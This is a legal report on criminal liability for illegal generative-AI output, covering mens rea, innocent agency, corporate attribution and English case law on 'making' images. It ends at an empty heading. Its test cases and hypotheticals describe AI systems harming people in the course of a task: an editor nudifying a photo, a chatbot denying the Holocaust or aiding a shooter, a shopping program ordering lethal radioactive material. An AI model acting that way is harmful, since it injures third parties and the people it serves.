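# Who Counts as the Author of Harmful AI Output Under Criminal Law

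## How criminal law finds an offender and how a model produces an output

Criminal liability for AI output concerns illegal content from generative models, which learn patterns from large collections of text or images and produce new text or images on request. This includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), sexual images of real adults who did not consent to them and, in some countries, Holocaust denial. Legislatures wrote most of the relevant offences with human makers in mind. With a generative model, a person can type a few words and get back an illegal picture or paragraph whose details no human chose. The person may have wanted something else, and the engineers who trained the model may never learn that the output exists.

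Courts have long experience with machines that copy. A photocopier reproduces what someone placed on the glass, so the search for an offender ends with that person. But a model adds material that nobody supplied. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes this as blurring "the line between tool and seemingly independent actor".

A criminal court must find a person (or, in some countries, a company) who did what a particular offence forbids, in the state of mind that offence requires. This is narrower than the everyday question of who the author of the output is.

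### The prohibited act and the mental element

A crime normally has two parts, and the prosecution must prove both. The prohibited act (*actus reus*) is the conduct the offence forbids, such as making or distributing an image. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind the offence requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Behind this pairing is a Latin maxim that an act is not culpable unless the mind is guilty. Lawyers have used the maxim for roughly a thousand years, according to *Mens Rea*, a survey for the US Congress (Foster, 2021).

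A crime requires an act or omission by a person. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute first produced in 1962 and that many US states have copied in part, an "act" is a bodily movement, and nobody is guilty without a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were able to do. A failure counts only if the offence says so or some other law imposes a duty to act. Typing a prompt and approving a product launch are bodily movements, but a model's computation is not, so a prosecutor has to tie the output to something a person did or had a duty to do. If the complaint that a company "let" its model produce something means only that the company installed no filter, the prosecutor has to show that it had a duty to install one, or else treat the launch of the unfiltered product as the act.

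Offences can also be divided into conduct, surrounding circumstances and results, and the required state of mind can differ for each. In Foster's example, an offence of knowingly killing a house pigeon, the prosecution would normally have to prove the defendant knew both that he was killing and that the bird was a house pigeon. With generated content, the conduct is rarely in doubt, since the user plainly entered a prompt. The argument is about whether the user knew what the model would produce, or knew that the person in the picture had not consented.

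Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists four mental states in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, ranks below these. German law and related legal systems also recognize conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*).

| Mental state | What the prosecution must prove | Example |
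|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wanted the result | A driver steers at a rival in order to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person was practically certain of the result, wanted or not | A driver fleeing the police goes straight through a packed crowd |
| Conditional intent | The person seriously foresaw the result as possible and accepted it | A racer crosses blind junctions on red, resigned to a fatal crash |
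| Recklessness | The person consciously ran a substantial and unjustified risk | A driver speeds down a crowded street, aware that he may hit someone |
| Negligence | The person should have noticed such a risk and did not | A driver on a long trip fails to notice that he is passing a school |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's mind | A driver with a broken speedometer exceeds the limit |

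Recklessness does not require that the harm be likely. The speeding driver in *Borden* counts as reckless even if his chance of hitting anyone is far below 50 per cent. American law treats wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding a fact one strongly suspects, as knowledge. Similarly, under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists is enough for knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Strict liability mostly covers minor matters. New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, which sets out the state's own ranking of mental states, requires a culpable state of mind for murders, felonies and misdemeanours but not for violations.

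No legal system uses all six rungs. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, explain that German law has only intent and negligence, with no recklessness in between, and that conditional intent has the same legal consequences as any other intent. If the offender had reasonable faith that the harm would not happen, German courts call it deliberate negligence. If the offender accepted that it might happen and went ahead, they call it intent. An American court could call both reckless. The distinction matters in Germany because the law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so.

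It can be hard to decide whether someone accepted the possibility of a death, even in a fatal car crash. On 31 January 2016 two men raced for about 3.4 kilometres along and beyond Berlin's Kurfürstendamm, ran several red lights and entered a junction at 160 km/h or more, where the limit was 50. One of them hit and killed a driver who had a green light. In February 2017 the Berlin Regional Court convicted both of murder, reasoning that they had accepted the possibility of a death. Defenders of the verdict compared the race to Russian roulette. Critics replied that a man who expects to win a race also expects to reach the finish, and pointed out that one driver kept asking after the crash how this could have happened. After appeals and a retrial, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld one man's murder conviction in June 2020 on the basis of conditional intent,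 as DW reported, and sent the other's case back for a third trial. A user who tells the police they never thought a model would produce a particular output is making the critics' argument.

Intent is hard to attribute to the companies behind a model because they are removed from its individual outputs. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, notes that intent requires at least foresight of the harm, and doubts that a general awareness that a system might cause damage is enough. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports a corporate example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. A company lets an autonomous system write to its investors, and no employee checks the messages before they go out, so nobody at the company knows that some of the statements are false.

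### Principal, accomplice, innocent agent

A principal, or perpetrator, commits the offence, whether personally or through another. An accomplice intentionally helps or encourages a principal. US federal law punishes the two alike (U.S. Department of Justice, *18 U.S.C. § 2*, 1998), while German law requires a lower sentence for someone who only assisted. The bigger difference is in what must be proved. For aiding and abetting, American prosecutors must normally show an affirmative act in support of the crime and the purpose of seeing it succeed, and Just Security's guide stresses that knowledge alone is not enough.

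The innocent agent is an older figure. If a man sends poison by courier in a sealed parcel and the recipient dies, the sender is the principal and the courier, who knew nothing, is the innocent agent. The federal provision covers the sender because it punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he did it himself. Under German law, the sender commits the offence "through another". The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies the same idea to the gravest crimes. Its Article 25, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible.

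Drafters of the innocent-agent rule had human go-betweens in mind, but its logic extends fairly easily to software. A user who deliberately has a model produce an illegal image is the principal, whether one calls the model an innocent agent or simply a tool.

The doctrine does not apply when the sender is innocent too, because it requires someone who knows what is in the parcel. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, draws a similar line. In "malicious interactions" a person uses or designs the system to commit a crime, and attribution is comparatively easy. In "dangerous interactions" everyone acts lawfully, but serious harm still results. There may then be no principal, and without a principal there is usually no accomplice. German law punishes assistance only if the person assisted committed an intentional unlawful act.

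### The steps of a generation

Several people or companies are involved in producing any output. The user enters the prompt, the developer trains or modifies the model, and the operator, who may also be the developer, runs it as a service or builds a product on it. This report uses "provider" for both developer and operator where the difference does not matter. Terms vary widely elsewhere. Just Security's guide uses "operator" only for a company that hosts its own model, and "integrator" for a company such as a bank that uses somebody else's model in its customer chatbot. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer".

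How much each of them controls depends on how the model reaches the public. In a hosted service, the model stays on the operator's machines and users send requests to it. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it in a hosted service | Who controls it with an open-weight model |
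|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer adjusts the parameters on a large body of text or images | Developer | Developer, then anyone who trains the copy further |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | Developer | Developer, then anyone who modifies the copy |
| Release | The public gets access | Operator, who can withdraw it | Developer, who cannot recall copies |
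| System prompt | Standing instructions reach the model before any user speaks | Operator | Whoever runs the copy |
| Prompt | Someone asks for something | User | User |
| Sampling | Software draws one output from many possible ones | Operator, through its settings | Whoever runs the copy |
| Filter | A separate program checks the request or the output | Operator | Whoever runs the copy, if they install one |
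| Delivery | The output reaches the user or the public | Operator | Whoever runs the copy |
| Storage | A copy remains somewhere | Operator's logs, user's device | Whoever runs the copy |

If a user runs an open-weight model at home, the user and operator in the right-hand column are the same person, and the developer's last act was to publish a file, perhaps a year earlier. If a third company hosts the model, that company is the operator. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) notes that a small number of organisations build the largest models, which others then train further and fit into their own products, and that this raises the question of who is "responsible" for the output. Criminal lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Sachoulidou points out that the problem is familiar from large corporations, and that the unpredictability of AI makes it worse because it may be impossible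 to identify the step at which something went wrong.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, by Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), is the closest legal study of this chain. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office took part in its analysis of German law. The team examined a scenario in which a user asks a model for CSAM, following it from development through publication, download, request and generation to later storage or sharing. They varied whether users download the model or reach it through an app, its purpose, the quality of its content moderation, and whether the service stores results or lets users share them. They conclude that a user who acts with at least conditional intent is generally the main offender. The individuals responsible for the model may be liable as supporters, and those factors can determine whether they are.

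A guilty mind must accompany the guilty act, and a developer that does not also operate the system finishes acting before the user decides anything. At release, the developer can foresee kinds of output but not the particular output at issue. An operator is in a different position because its system is still running when the request arrives, and it may see from its logs what users are doing.

Refusal training and filters also do not fully prevent harmful output. In older, rule-based software, a programmer wrote the rules, and the same input gave the same output. The Law Commission explains that modern models instead learn from data, and that even their developers struggle to say why they produce a given result. Refusal training therefore gives a model a strong tendency to decline certain requests rather than a fixed rule. The filter is usually a learned program too, and it makes errors of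 its own.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model does not store an answer to each question. At every step it assigns a score to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual formula gives token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

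where *T*, the temperature, is a setting the operator chooses. Take two candidates with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the favourite comes up about 88 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 about 98 per cent. The draw then shapes everything after it, since the model computes each new token from the ones before. A refusal and an answer begin with different words, so one unlikely draw near the start can separate them. Many image generators get their variety from another source: they start from random noise and refine it into a picture, and different noise yields a different picture.

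Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that outputs often vary even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. The main cause is that servers process many users' prompts together to save time, and the size of the group changes the order in which the machine adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference of this kind can change which one is chosen. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix that replaces the affected calculations with versions that do not depend on the size of the group. An operator can thus choose to make its outputs repeatable, but a user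 still cannot foresee the output of a prompt they have never tried.

Because of this randomness, an investigator who enters the defendant's prompt again may get something harmless, so the stored copy or the log becomes the evidence. The randomness also affects the mental element. Suppose, for illustration, that a model declines a certain forbidden request 99.9 per cent of the time. A person who sends it once runs a risk of one in a thousand. An operator that receives it 10,000 times should expect about ten forbidden outputs, and the chance of producing none is about one in 22,000. The legal definition of knowledge of a result uses the phrase "practically certain". A forbidden output can therefore be very unlikely for the user and nearly certain for the operator, although the operator cannot tell which request will produce it. It is far from obvious whether statistical certainty of this sort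 amounts to knowledge in the legal sense, and a prosecutor would still need an offence that fits the operator's own conduct.

### Which verb the offence uses

Criminal offences are defined by conduct. Depending on the country and the content, the law may forbid making a thing, possessing it, distributing it, publishing it or assisting someone else to do any of these. Criminal statutes rarely use the word "author", and looking for the author can mislead because it suggests that each output has exactly one. One person may be guilty of making an image, another of keeping it and another of passing it on, or no one may be guilty because the law does not forbid what they did. Panattoni observed in 2025 that EU law criminalised the mere creation of content only in the case of child sexual abuse material, including artificial images, and that most other content offences, such as those covering terrorist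 propaganda, began with dissemination. Under rules like those, no one commits a crime if a vile text stays on the user's screen, even when it is clear who wrote the prompt.

### Three test cases

Three situations put these notions under strain in different places. Real events lie behind cases B and C.

**Case A.** A user uploads a holiday photo of an adult acquaintance to an image editor and asks it to make the photo "more glamorous". The editor returns a nude image of the acquaintance, who never agreed to one. The user supplied the photo and the prompt, and the operator's system added the nudity. If the user foresaw such a result and accepted it, a German court could find intent, while an American court would probably treat this as recklessness and then check whether the offence requires more. If the user never considered that possibility, there may be no principal offender. In Germany,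 that would also rule out charging the provider with assistance, leaving only the harder theory that someone at the provider committed the offence directly.

**Case B.** In a public thread on a social network, a user asks a chatbot a question about the history of the Second World War, and the bot's reply denies the Holocaust. Public denial is a crime in Germany and France but protected speech in the United States. The user's conduct is the most innocent of the three cases because the user only asked a question. The relevant act is publishing, and the operator's system published the reply without any employee reading it first. If a reader complains an hour later and the reply stays up, the operator knows about it from then on, so its state of mind becomes more culpable even though the text has not changed.

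**Case C.** Over some weeks, a user asks a chatbot factual questions about weapons and a university campus, and gets accurate answers. The user then goes to the campus and shoots people. None of the answers was illegal to write, keep or publish, and a librarian might have given most of them. Hunters, novelists and nervous parents ask many of the same questions. The user is clearly the principal. The dispute is over whether the provider assisted the crime, and so over what anyone there knew and wanted while the user was typing.

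## Whether a model or a company can be the offender

In late 2014 a group of artists gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week and had it buy random items from an online black market. The program, called the Random Darknet Shopper, bought fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills, and a Swiss gallery exhibited them. Prosecutors in St Gallen seized the pills and the program. Three months later they dropped the charges because the public interest in the issues behind the artwork justified exhibiting the drugs. They never had to settle who had bought the pills, which the program, not the artists, had selected.

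Lagioia and Sartor's *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2019) uses the case to examine whether a program could itself be an offender. The best-known defender of that idea is the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, whose *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) sets out three models. Under "perpetration via another", the programmer or user commits the offence and the machine is an innocent agent. Under the "natural probable consequence" model, a programmer or user is liable for an offence they did not plan but should have foreseen. Under "direct liability", the AI system is the offender. Hallevy defends direct liability by arguing that the law can convict any entity that meets every element of an offence, and he sees no substantive legal difference between convicting an AI system and convicting a company.

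### The argument for convicting a model

The argument holds only if the model performs the prohibited act, it has something equivalent to a guilty mind, and punishing it would do some good.

**The act.** Lagioia and Sartor think an AI system can easily meet the act requirement. They treat the prohibited act as purely external, so a sleepwalker who breaks a window has performed it, although he is not guilty of anything. By the same reasoning, a program that orders ecstasy has bought ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that American law also requires the act to be voluntary. On one standard account, a movement is voluntary only if conscious mental representations guide it, which rules out the sleepwalker and presumably the program. A legislature would need a new statute to drop this requirement for offences that only AI systems can commit, or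 to impose duties on AI systems and punish any breach as an omission.

Most of the dispute is about whether a program can have a guilty mind. Lagioia and Sartor start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention as a commitment to a plan. Engineers have built programs on this pattern, with separate stores for beliefs, goals and plans. Suppose someone tells such a program to find a music track at the lowest price within 15 minutes. When the time is up, the program has recorded a belief that a certain seller is cheapest and selected a plan to buy from that seller. Lagioia and Sartor think it is meaningful to call this an intention.

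Chatbots do not have labelled compartments of this kind, so nobody can inspect one to find out what it intended. Abbott and Sarch offer a test based on behaviour. Under their test, an agent intends an outcome if it looks for ways to make that outcome more likely and adjusts its conduct to match. For example, a driver who means to hit a pedestrian will swerve towards the pedestrian if they jump aside, while a driver who merely foresees a collision will not. Similarly, they say a system knows a fact if it confirms the fact when asked, acts as if it were true and revises its plans on learning otherwise.

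Agents that plan and correct their course over long tasks pass this test much more easily than anything that existed in 2019. But the test is less helpful than one might expect in the cases at hand. In case A, the image editor refined a picture step by step, and it is unclear whether it was steering towards a nude or simply arrived at one. In case C, the chatbot adapted its answers to the questions, but it did nothing to make a shooting more likely beyond answering them, and it would have told a novelist the same things. Sheppard (2026), a defence lawyer, thinks ChatGPT would be an accomplice to a Florida shooting if it were a person. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, she suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind. She describes a chatbot that can tell a crime is coming and helps anyway, which resembles knowledge more than intent.

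A deeper objection is that functional states are not enough. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reports that most scholars reject criminal responsibility for AI, and agrees with them, because AI systems lack the conscious awareness that intent and recklessness require. Abbott and Sarch accept that AI systems are not conscious, but reply that criminal law judges people by whether their conduct shows insufficient regard for legally protected interests. They argue that a company can also fail this standard without being conscious, for example if it carries on as before after employees report that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water.

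Lagioia and Sartor add a comparison with psychopaths, who may understand rules and penalties without feeling their moral force. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible, so moral feeling cannot be a condition of guilt.

Neither comparison fully fits a model. A company's knowledge belongs to its employees, who are conscious, and a psychopath has experiences even if he lacks moral ones. The law has no established example of an offender that neither has experiences nor acts through people who do. One could still argue that criminal liability never depended on experience, but a court could not reach that conclusion just by following precedent.

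A model's state of mind would also be hard to prove. Lagioia and Sartor note that the system's configuration at the time may be gone or unreadable, and that a system able to report on its own states might report them falsely. Abbott and Sarch worry about arbitrary results, such as punishing a self-driving car that contains a readable rule to run over anyone who makes a rude gesture at it, but not a car that learned to do the same thing in a way nobody can explain.

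Abbott and Sarch concede that convicting one AI system would not deter others, because AI systems are not built to respond to such news. A conviction could still deter people, because an owner who might lose a valuable system has a reason to keep it from doing harm. Victims might also want an official condemnation, but Abbott and Sarch cite the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that if it is unjust for a crowd to demand blood, it is unjust to give the crowd what it wants.

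But if the penalty works by deterring the owner, the law can penalise the owner directly. Lagioia and Sartor describe how this could influence even a self-interested program, such as one that trades on a market to maximise its own funds. If the state fines the user whenever the program commits fraud, and the user deducts each fine from those funds, the program has the same reason to avoid fraud as if a court had fined it.

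Retraining, the obvious form of rehabilitation, does not require a conviction either. Destroying an open-weight model would achieve little, since deleting the file from one server leaves copies on others.

The drawbacks are easier to identify. A court can only try a legal person, so an AI system would need that status. Abbott and Sarch fear that even a status limited to duties would gradually come to include rights, as it did for American corporations. They conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI but that less disruptive measures would achieve the same ends. Lagioia and Sartor call punishing AI "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative" in present circumstances. The objection that punishment is unnecessary is probably the strongest, because it would hold even if AI systems turned out to have minds.

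### Acting through a model

Because a model cannot be an offender, the law has to connect its output to a human. This is simple when someone misuses a model deliberately. The wording of the American provision on causing an act to be done, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), does not require the go-between to be human, so a prosecutor does not have to settle whether a model is an agent, a tool or something in between.

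The German rule is narrower. Section 25 of the Criminal Code covers a person who commits an offence "through another", and German lawyers take "another" to mean a human being whom that person controls, for instance by deceiving him. A model is not a human being, so a user who deliberately generates an illegal image commits the offence himself, much as if he had drawn it.

Coco reaches the same view of the Rome Statute, which refers to acting through another person. Some scholars would extend this provision to cover AI systems. Coco objects that a model is an instrument, rather than something used "like an instrument", so a specialist who corrupts an enemy's targeting data to make its weapons strike hospitals has in effect carried out the attack personally. He adds that the label matters little in practice, since the human is a perpetrator either way.

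In many legal systems, another person's free and informed decision can break the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and its result. A user who blames the model's apparent choices cannot rely on this rule, whether the model is classed as a tool or as an innocent agent. A tool makes no decisions, and an innocent agent's decisions do not break the chain, just as an adult who has a five-year-old deliver drugs cannot blame the child. The defence could work only if the model were a responsible agent, and the law does not treat it as one.

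### Output that nobody wanted

Abbott and Sarch stress that innocent agency requires the person behind the agent to intend the prohibited result, or at least to know that the agent will bring it about. In case A, the only intent the editor could carry out was the user's, and the user wanted a glamorous photo, not a nude one. In case B, the user wanted an answer to a history question and the operator wanted a working chatbot, but neither wanted the chatbot to deny the Holocaust.

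Prosecutors can sometimes avoid this problem. If an offence requires only recklessness or negligence, they can charge a human for taking the risk, without relying on innocent agency. If the user was already committing a crime, some rules make him liable for consequences he did not plan. Under the American felony murder rule, for example, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder.

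Lagioia and Sartor apply a related idea to a version of the Random Darknet Shopper that buys drugs, as its artists wanted, but also buys weapons. They would hold the artists liable for the weapons if that purchase was a probable consequence of the plan. They present this as the rule in both continental Europe and England, which is too broad. The UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a companion's further crime is only evidence of intending it, and under German law a joint offender is not liable for what another does beyond the common plan.

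These doctrines don't help if nobody did anything wrong. Abbott and Sarch imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. From online discussions of engineering projects, it learns to order radioactive material on the dark web. It has the material delivered to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this. Nobody had a criminal intent that the program could carry out as an innocent agent, nobody was reckless or negligent, and there is no underlying crime on which to base liability. Abbott and Sarch call this a "Hard AI Crime".

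They would fill the gap by designating in advance a human or a company to be answerable. This "Responsible Person" would by default be the manufacturer or supplier of a commercial product. For other systems it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, then the user. The Responsible Person would have duties of supervision, and negligently failing in them would be an offence. They are much more doubtful about punishing a Responsible Person who is not at fault. They also reject a general crime of building systems that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, because most early developers of the internet would have been guilty of it.

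Lagioia and Sartor would extend recklessness instead. A user who knows that a bot might make unlawful purchases would be liable for the ecstasy it bought, even if he never thought of drugs. This would make more people liable, but it weakens the link between what someone foresaw and what the court convicts him of. For example, a user who knew that an image editor sometimes "goes too far" could be liable for a nude he had never imagined.

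The remaining option is to leave the gap open. Sachoulidou considers this the best answer when the chain of causation was unforeseeable, because convicting someone anyway would use that person merely as a means of reducing impunity. This seems right for a case like the Harvard one. It is less persuasive for a commercial chatbot that produces illegal output every week, because the operator, usually a company, can foresee that it will happen again.

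### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company has no mind, but most legal systems already have a way of giving it one. They differ on whose mind they borrow.

| Legal system | Whose offence counts against the company | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Any employee acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit | Conviction |
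| England and Wales | A person who is the company's "directing mind" or, under recent statutes, a senior manager acting within actual or apparent authority | Conviction |
| Germany | A person in a leading position | Regulatory fine, no conviction |
| France | An organ or representative, such as the board or chief executive, acting on the company's behalf | Conviction, with an exception for press offences |

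Under the American rule, a company can be punished for what its employees do, even if they are not senior. The rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which a railway and its assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The company argued that the crimes of individual employees were not its own. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a company acts only through its agents. For many offences, the *Model Penal Code* is stricter and requires that high officials were involved.

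Some federal courts go further and let a jury add together what different employees knew, as an appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). If an operator's safety staff see forbidden images in the logs but the product team, which decides whether to keep the service running, does not, a prosecutor could use this rule to argue that the company knew. Abbott and Sarch defend a version of the rule that applies when an organisation has culpably blocked the flow of information, which would make it risky to keep the two teams apart on purpose.

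English law long took a narrow view of whose acts count as a company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had advertised a low price for washing powder but charged a customer more, because the manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that a branch manager was not the company's directing mind, so his failure was not Tesco's. This "identification doctrine" made small firms easier to convict than large ones, whose directors rarely do the day-to-day work themselves.

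Parliament has loosened the rule for attributing crimes to companies in two stages. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty when a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, which can include people well below the board. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the rule to offences in general. The second change matters more for generated content, because the 2023 Act did not cover offences concerning sexual images. A senior manager must still have committed the offence with the required state of mind, so the knowledge of an engineer who is not a senior manager is not enough.

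German courts cannot convict companies of crimes. On the traditional view, criminal guilt is a personal reproach that only a human being can deserve. If a person in a leading position commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it, the authorities can impose a regulatory fine on the company. Failing to supervise staff properly is itself a regulatory offence and can lead to the same fine. A government bill for tougher corporate sanctions lapsed in 2021. So a German prosecutor investigating a model provider looks for individuals, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' Bavarian analysis of CSAM cases concerns the people responsible for a model.

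Under the French Criminal Code, a company can be convicted of offences that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf, and convicting the company does not protect the individuals. Prosecutors can pursue both together, as in the investigation of the social network X and its managers that Paris prosecutors opened in 2025. French courts expect the judgment to identify the organ or representative who acted. Press offences are an exception, because French law generally holds individuals responsible for them and not the company. This exception is relevant to case B because French law treats Holocaust denial as a press offence.

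### Whether a model can count as an employee

American companies can be liable for crimes committed by junior employees, and they now give models work that junior employees used to do. An article in Just Security therefore predicts that prosecutors will ask whether a model acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. Both conditions look easy to meet with a commercial chatbot, because the company sells its replies.

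The closest ruling so far is a civil one, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), in which a chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal found the airline negligent and did not rely on an employer's liability for employees.

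The rule in *New York Central* attributes both an employee's act and his state of mind to the company. A court can treat a model's output as the company's own act, since the company runs the system. But the railway's manager knew that he was paying a rebate, and the court attributed that knowledge to the railway. If a model knows nothing in the legal sense, there is no knowledge to attribute. Treating the model as an employee therefore doesn't resolve the dispute over functional intent, although the company, unlike the model, can pay a fine. If an offence requires no guilty mind, the comparison is unnecessary, because running the system may be enough for liability.

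If an American court accepted that a model can know things, an operator would be liable even for output that its model had been trained to refuse, under the reasoning of *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972). In that case, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a company whose purchasing agent had threatened a supplier, even though his superiors had told him not to. Good refusal training might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but it would not be a defence.

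The European rules leave much less room for this. Under the 2023 Act, a senior manager must be an individual, which a model is not. German and French law also look for a human leader or representative. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose unsupervised system sends false statements to investors. In England, the company would not be guilty of fraud unless a senior manager had dishonestly let the statements go out, knowing they might be untrue. The newer offence of failing to prevent fraud would not apply either, because it requires that a person committed fraud. An American prosecutor could at least argue that the company was guilty, if a court accepted that the system knew the statements were false.

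## Who makes or creates the output

Statutes on illegal images usually forbid people to "make", "produce" or "create" them. The usual view is that a user who asks a model for such an image has made it. In England this view rests on cases about downloading from about twenty years before image generators reached the public.

### How "make" came to cover downloading

Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 originally made it an offence to take, distribute or show indecent photographs of children. In 1994 Parliament added the verb "make" and the term "pseudo-photograph", which means any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The amendment responded to new computer technology, including software for composite pictures. Prosecutors soon used the amendment against people who had only downloaded images from the internet.

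In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal approved this. Jonathan Bowden had downloaded the images for his own use and printed some. The prosecution accepted that his copies were visually identical to existing images. His barrister argued that "make" meant "create" and did not cover downloading. The court instead applied the dictionary meaning, "to cause to exist; to produce by action, to bring about", under which a person who downloads a picture from a foreign website makes a new copy in England. It upheld the convictions but replaced the prison sentence with a conditional discharge.

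A few months later, in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a lower court reluctantly followed *Bowden*, as it was required to. The judge called it "problematic enough" to treat intentional copying as making, and refused to include copies that a browser saves without the user's knowledge.

In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal then extended making to viewing. Smith had opened e-mail attachments, and Jayson had clicked through web pages without saving anything himself. The court held that calling an image to the screen is making it, even if it stays there for only a second and the viewer never means to return to it. The act must be deliberate, and the person must know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child, so someone who opens an unsolicited attachment with no idea what it contains is not guilty.

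The trial judge in Jayson described browsing as converting electronic information, which did not yet exist as a picture for the user, into an image on his screen. He was talking about web pages in 2001, but the description fits an image generator at least as well.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, now interprets "making" an indecent image of a child very widely. Its guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, counts watching a live stream, visiting a site where such images pop up automatically, and receiving one unasked in a group chat. Prosecutors often prefer this charge to possession because the maximum sentence is higher and they need not show that the suspect could still open the file. The defence of having a legitimate reason, which is available for possession and distribution, does not apply to making,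 so a researcher who generated such an image to test a filter would need a specific exemption. If an AI image would look like a photograph when printed, prosecutors charge it as a pseudo-photograph.

### Why the user is usually the maker

The law, as courts had already extended it, covers people who generate such images. *AI-Generated Indecent Images and UK Criminal Law*, by the defence firm Reeds Solicitors, accepts that a person normally makes an image by intentionally causing a device to create it, and that using AI does not change this. A prompter is in one way an easier case than Bowden, because the picture did not exist anywhere until he asked for it. The law would cover him even if Bowden's barrister had persuaded the court that making means creating something new.

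The user is also normally the only person who wants that particular image and knows it is coming. The operator's staff usually do not know about the request, and the model cannot be an offender. Prompts are also good evidence, since the CPS already relies on a suspect's search terms to prove making, and a prompt is usually more explicit than a search.

After *Smith and Jayson*, an English prosecutor may not need to establish who made the image on the server. When the output appears on the screen of a user in England, the user makes the image again there, even if the server is abroad. But the phrase "cause to exist" is broad enough to cover the operator too, since its machines generate the image, so one image can have several makers. The operator is not normally liable because nobody there knows about the image.

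The convictions so far follow the usual view. In June 2024, a coffee shop customer in Springfield, Missouri, reported that Jeremy Koppenhaver was trying to generate illegal images on his laptop. Police seized the laptop and found such images, which he had made on an AI image website. On 2 June 2026, a federal jury convicted him of producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse and of receiving child pornography (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography and Using AI*, 2026). The receiving count concerned images of real children.

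The jury treated Koppenhaver as the producer although he had used someone else's website. But juries give no reasons, so the verdict does not bind other courts on what "produce" means. The federal statute 18 U.S.C. § 1466A suits such cases because it does not require the child to exist. Prosecutors also used it to charge Steven Anderegg in Wisconsin in 2024, but the main legal dispute in his case is about possession.

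In Britain, Thomas Rowley received a 15-month sentence in 2025, suspended for two years. He had more than 1,900 images, some generated with his own prompts, according to the defence firm Kangs Solicitors. In a much more serious case, a court sentenced Hugh Nelson on 28 October 2024 to 18 years in prison and a further six on extended licence. His conduct included encouraging others to rape children, so his sentence is a poor guide to the usual penalty for making images.

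People in online chatrooms asked Nelson for illegal images, and he made them on a computer, sometimes from photographs of real children. The CPS says he earned about £5,000 from this over 18 months. Nelson was clearly the maker, and his customers had only asked for the images. If a model replaces Nelson, the customers still send a description and receive a picture, but no other person makes the image for them.

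### Creating and requesting as separate offences

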